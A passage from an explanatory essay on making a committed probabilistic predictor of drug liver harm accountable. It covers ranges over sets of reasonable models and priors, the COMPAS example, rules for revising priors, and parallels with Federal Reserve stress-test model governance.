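Here $t(f)$ is the answer of interest, $L$ measures how badly the model fits, and $\theta$ is the worst fit allowed. Suppose three patients have enzyme levels of 20, 40 and 60, and the model predicts the same level for all three. The best fit is 40, with a total squared error of 800. If an analyst may accept up to 10% more error, they can choose any level from 34.8 to 45.2.

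Coker and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether defendants will reoffend. They fitted their own model to 1,000 defendants and allowed any version with a loss within 5% of the best. Of ten people with the highest COMPAS score, nine had an interval that covered both predictions, meaning one reasonable model would predict that they would reoffend and another that they wouldn't. Ten people is a small sample, and the model lacked facts that the courts had. One man with no previous offences got a low interval because the model's data didn't include his current charges, among them battery, tampering with a victim and delivering cocaine.

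### Who chooses the set?

Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, because the data don't determine the right error tolerance. Coker and colleagues accept that their method doesn't remove this discretion. In one of their simulations, with 500 observations and a true treatment effect of 2, the best estimate was 2.16. Allowing 10% more error gave an interval from 1.52 to 2.80. By their formula, that tolerance corresponds to about seven standard errors either way. A conventional 95% confidence interval corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.8% and would run from roughly 1.98 to 2.34.

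An interested party can use the same freedom with priors to widen or narrow the range of results. A company that faces damaging evidence wants a wide range, which makes the evidence look inconclusive. If it gets a prior of 0.01 for liver damage into the set, the range after one high blood test runs from 0.03 to 0.92. A prior of 0.001 would lower the bottom of the range to 0.23 even for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 300. A company with favourable evidence wants a narrow set of priors, so that its result looks settled.

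The builder can commit to the set of priors, as it would to a single prior. It then gains nothing by picking a favourite after the query, because the range includes every prior's answer. The commitment should also cover the rule for admitting priors. For example, the company, its critics and the regulator might each propose one, with a written justification and a minimum score on past queries whose answers are known. Printing each prior's answer next to the range would also help readers see whether one outlier accounts for most of the width.

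The range of probabilities may straddle the regulator's threshold, so the regulator should announce beforehand what it will do in that case. Under the Fed's new stress test rules, banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one with the larger losses will count, according to 凤凰网's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Fed's vote. A drug regulator could similarly use the highest probability of harm in the range. This would protect patients but block more good drugs, and it would give whoever proposes the most pessimistic prior a great deal of power.

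Coker and colleagues count priors among the choices an analyst can exploit, but they advise against building a single Bayesian model of every possible choice, because each addition would need further priors that nobody has good grounds for. This is a fair objection to long lists of priors, but a set of three or five complete priors, each with an argument behind it, avoids most of the problem. For a learned prior, even a set this small takes a lot of compute, because each member may need its own training run.

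### Changing a committed prior

A range over frozen priors still can't include an explanation that nobody had thought of. If doctors discover a new way for drugs to damage the liver, no evidence can raise its probability if the prior set it to zero, and a hypothesis generator trained before the discovery might not propose it even if the prior gave it some weight. A predictor left unchanged for years also becomes out of date on ordinary facts, unless users supply all the new ones with each query.

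Not every update changes the prior. If a builder keeps $P_0$ and adds new trials under a data rule it has already committed to, the new posterior, $P_0(\cdot \mid D_{n'})$, follows from the old commitment. The Federal Reserve's 2019 policy makes a similar distinction. When the Fed re-estimates a model on new data, the result applies at once, but highly material changes to a model's concept take effect over two years. Staff run the new model on earlier years' data and count the change as highly material if it moves any bank's main capital ratio by half a percentage point or more.

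Changes to the prior itself need tighter rules. The minimum is to date each version and keep the old ones, so that people can still check old answers. But a version with a known fault then stays available, and someone may keep quoting it.

A fixed calendar keeps a builder from timing a change to suit a particular query. According to KPMG, the Fed's proposed calendar set deadlines of 15 May for model documentation and 15 October for the next year's scenarios, with at least 30 days for comment. But a company that knows a stricter version is coming can submit its drug early. Barr also warns that a long public review every year could leave models "ossified" while banks invent new products. A predictor's calendar probably needs an exception for urgent faults, which a builder could also abuse. Publishing the original answer next to every emergency correction would be one safeguard.

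The builder should also state its reasons and commit to the new version before anyone sees its answers. Otherwise it can draft several revisions and keep the one with the most convenient effects. The size test that the Fed uses can be run afterwards on old queries. For the Scientist AI, the ban on training signals from an answer's consequences would rule out some reasons. The builder could cite new evidence about immune reactions, for example, but not that its clients lost too many approvals because of the last version.

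Valid corrections can still bias a predictor if people propose only those that favour them. Barr describes a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and stay silent about errors in their favour. He says this had begun before any comments arrived, since new versions of three of the Fed's models would have raised projected capital by about \$115 billion. Suppose critics find four small faults a year in the liver predictor, and correcting each would move the log-odds of harm by 0.1, half of them up and half down. If drug companies argue only for the downward corrections and the builder adopts only what someone argues for, ten years of valid corrections lower the log-odds by 2, which turns a 50% probability of harm into 12%. A log of every proposed correction, including the rejected ones, would make this bias visible.

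Finally, the old and new versions can answer the same queries for a time, so that users see what the revision changed. The Fed will instead average each bank's last two results, starting in 2028 so that only models the public has reviewed go into the average. It expects its reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If $x_t$ is this year's result, the average changes from one year to the next by

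$$\frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2}$$

which is half as large as an ordinary yearly change if the results vary independently.

Averaging works well for random variation but is a poor way to correct a mistake. Suppose the old liver predictor gives 0.43 because it ignores immune reactions, and the new one gives 0.75. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.60, which leaves half of the known error in place. The regulator learns more from seeing both predictions and the reason they differ. But the drug company could then advertise the lower number, so the rules should specify in advance which version counts for the decision.
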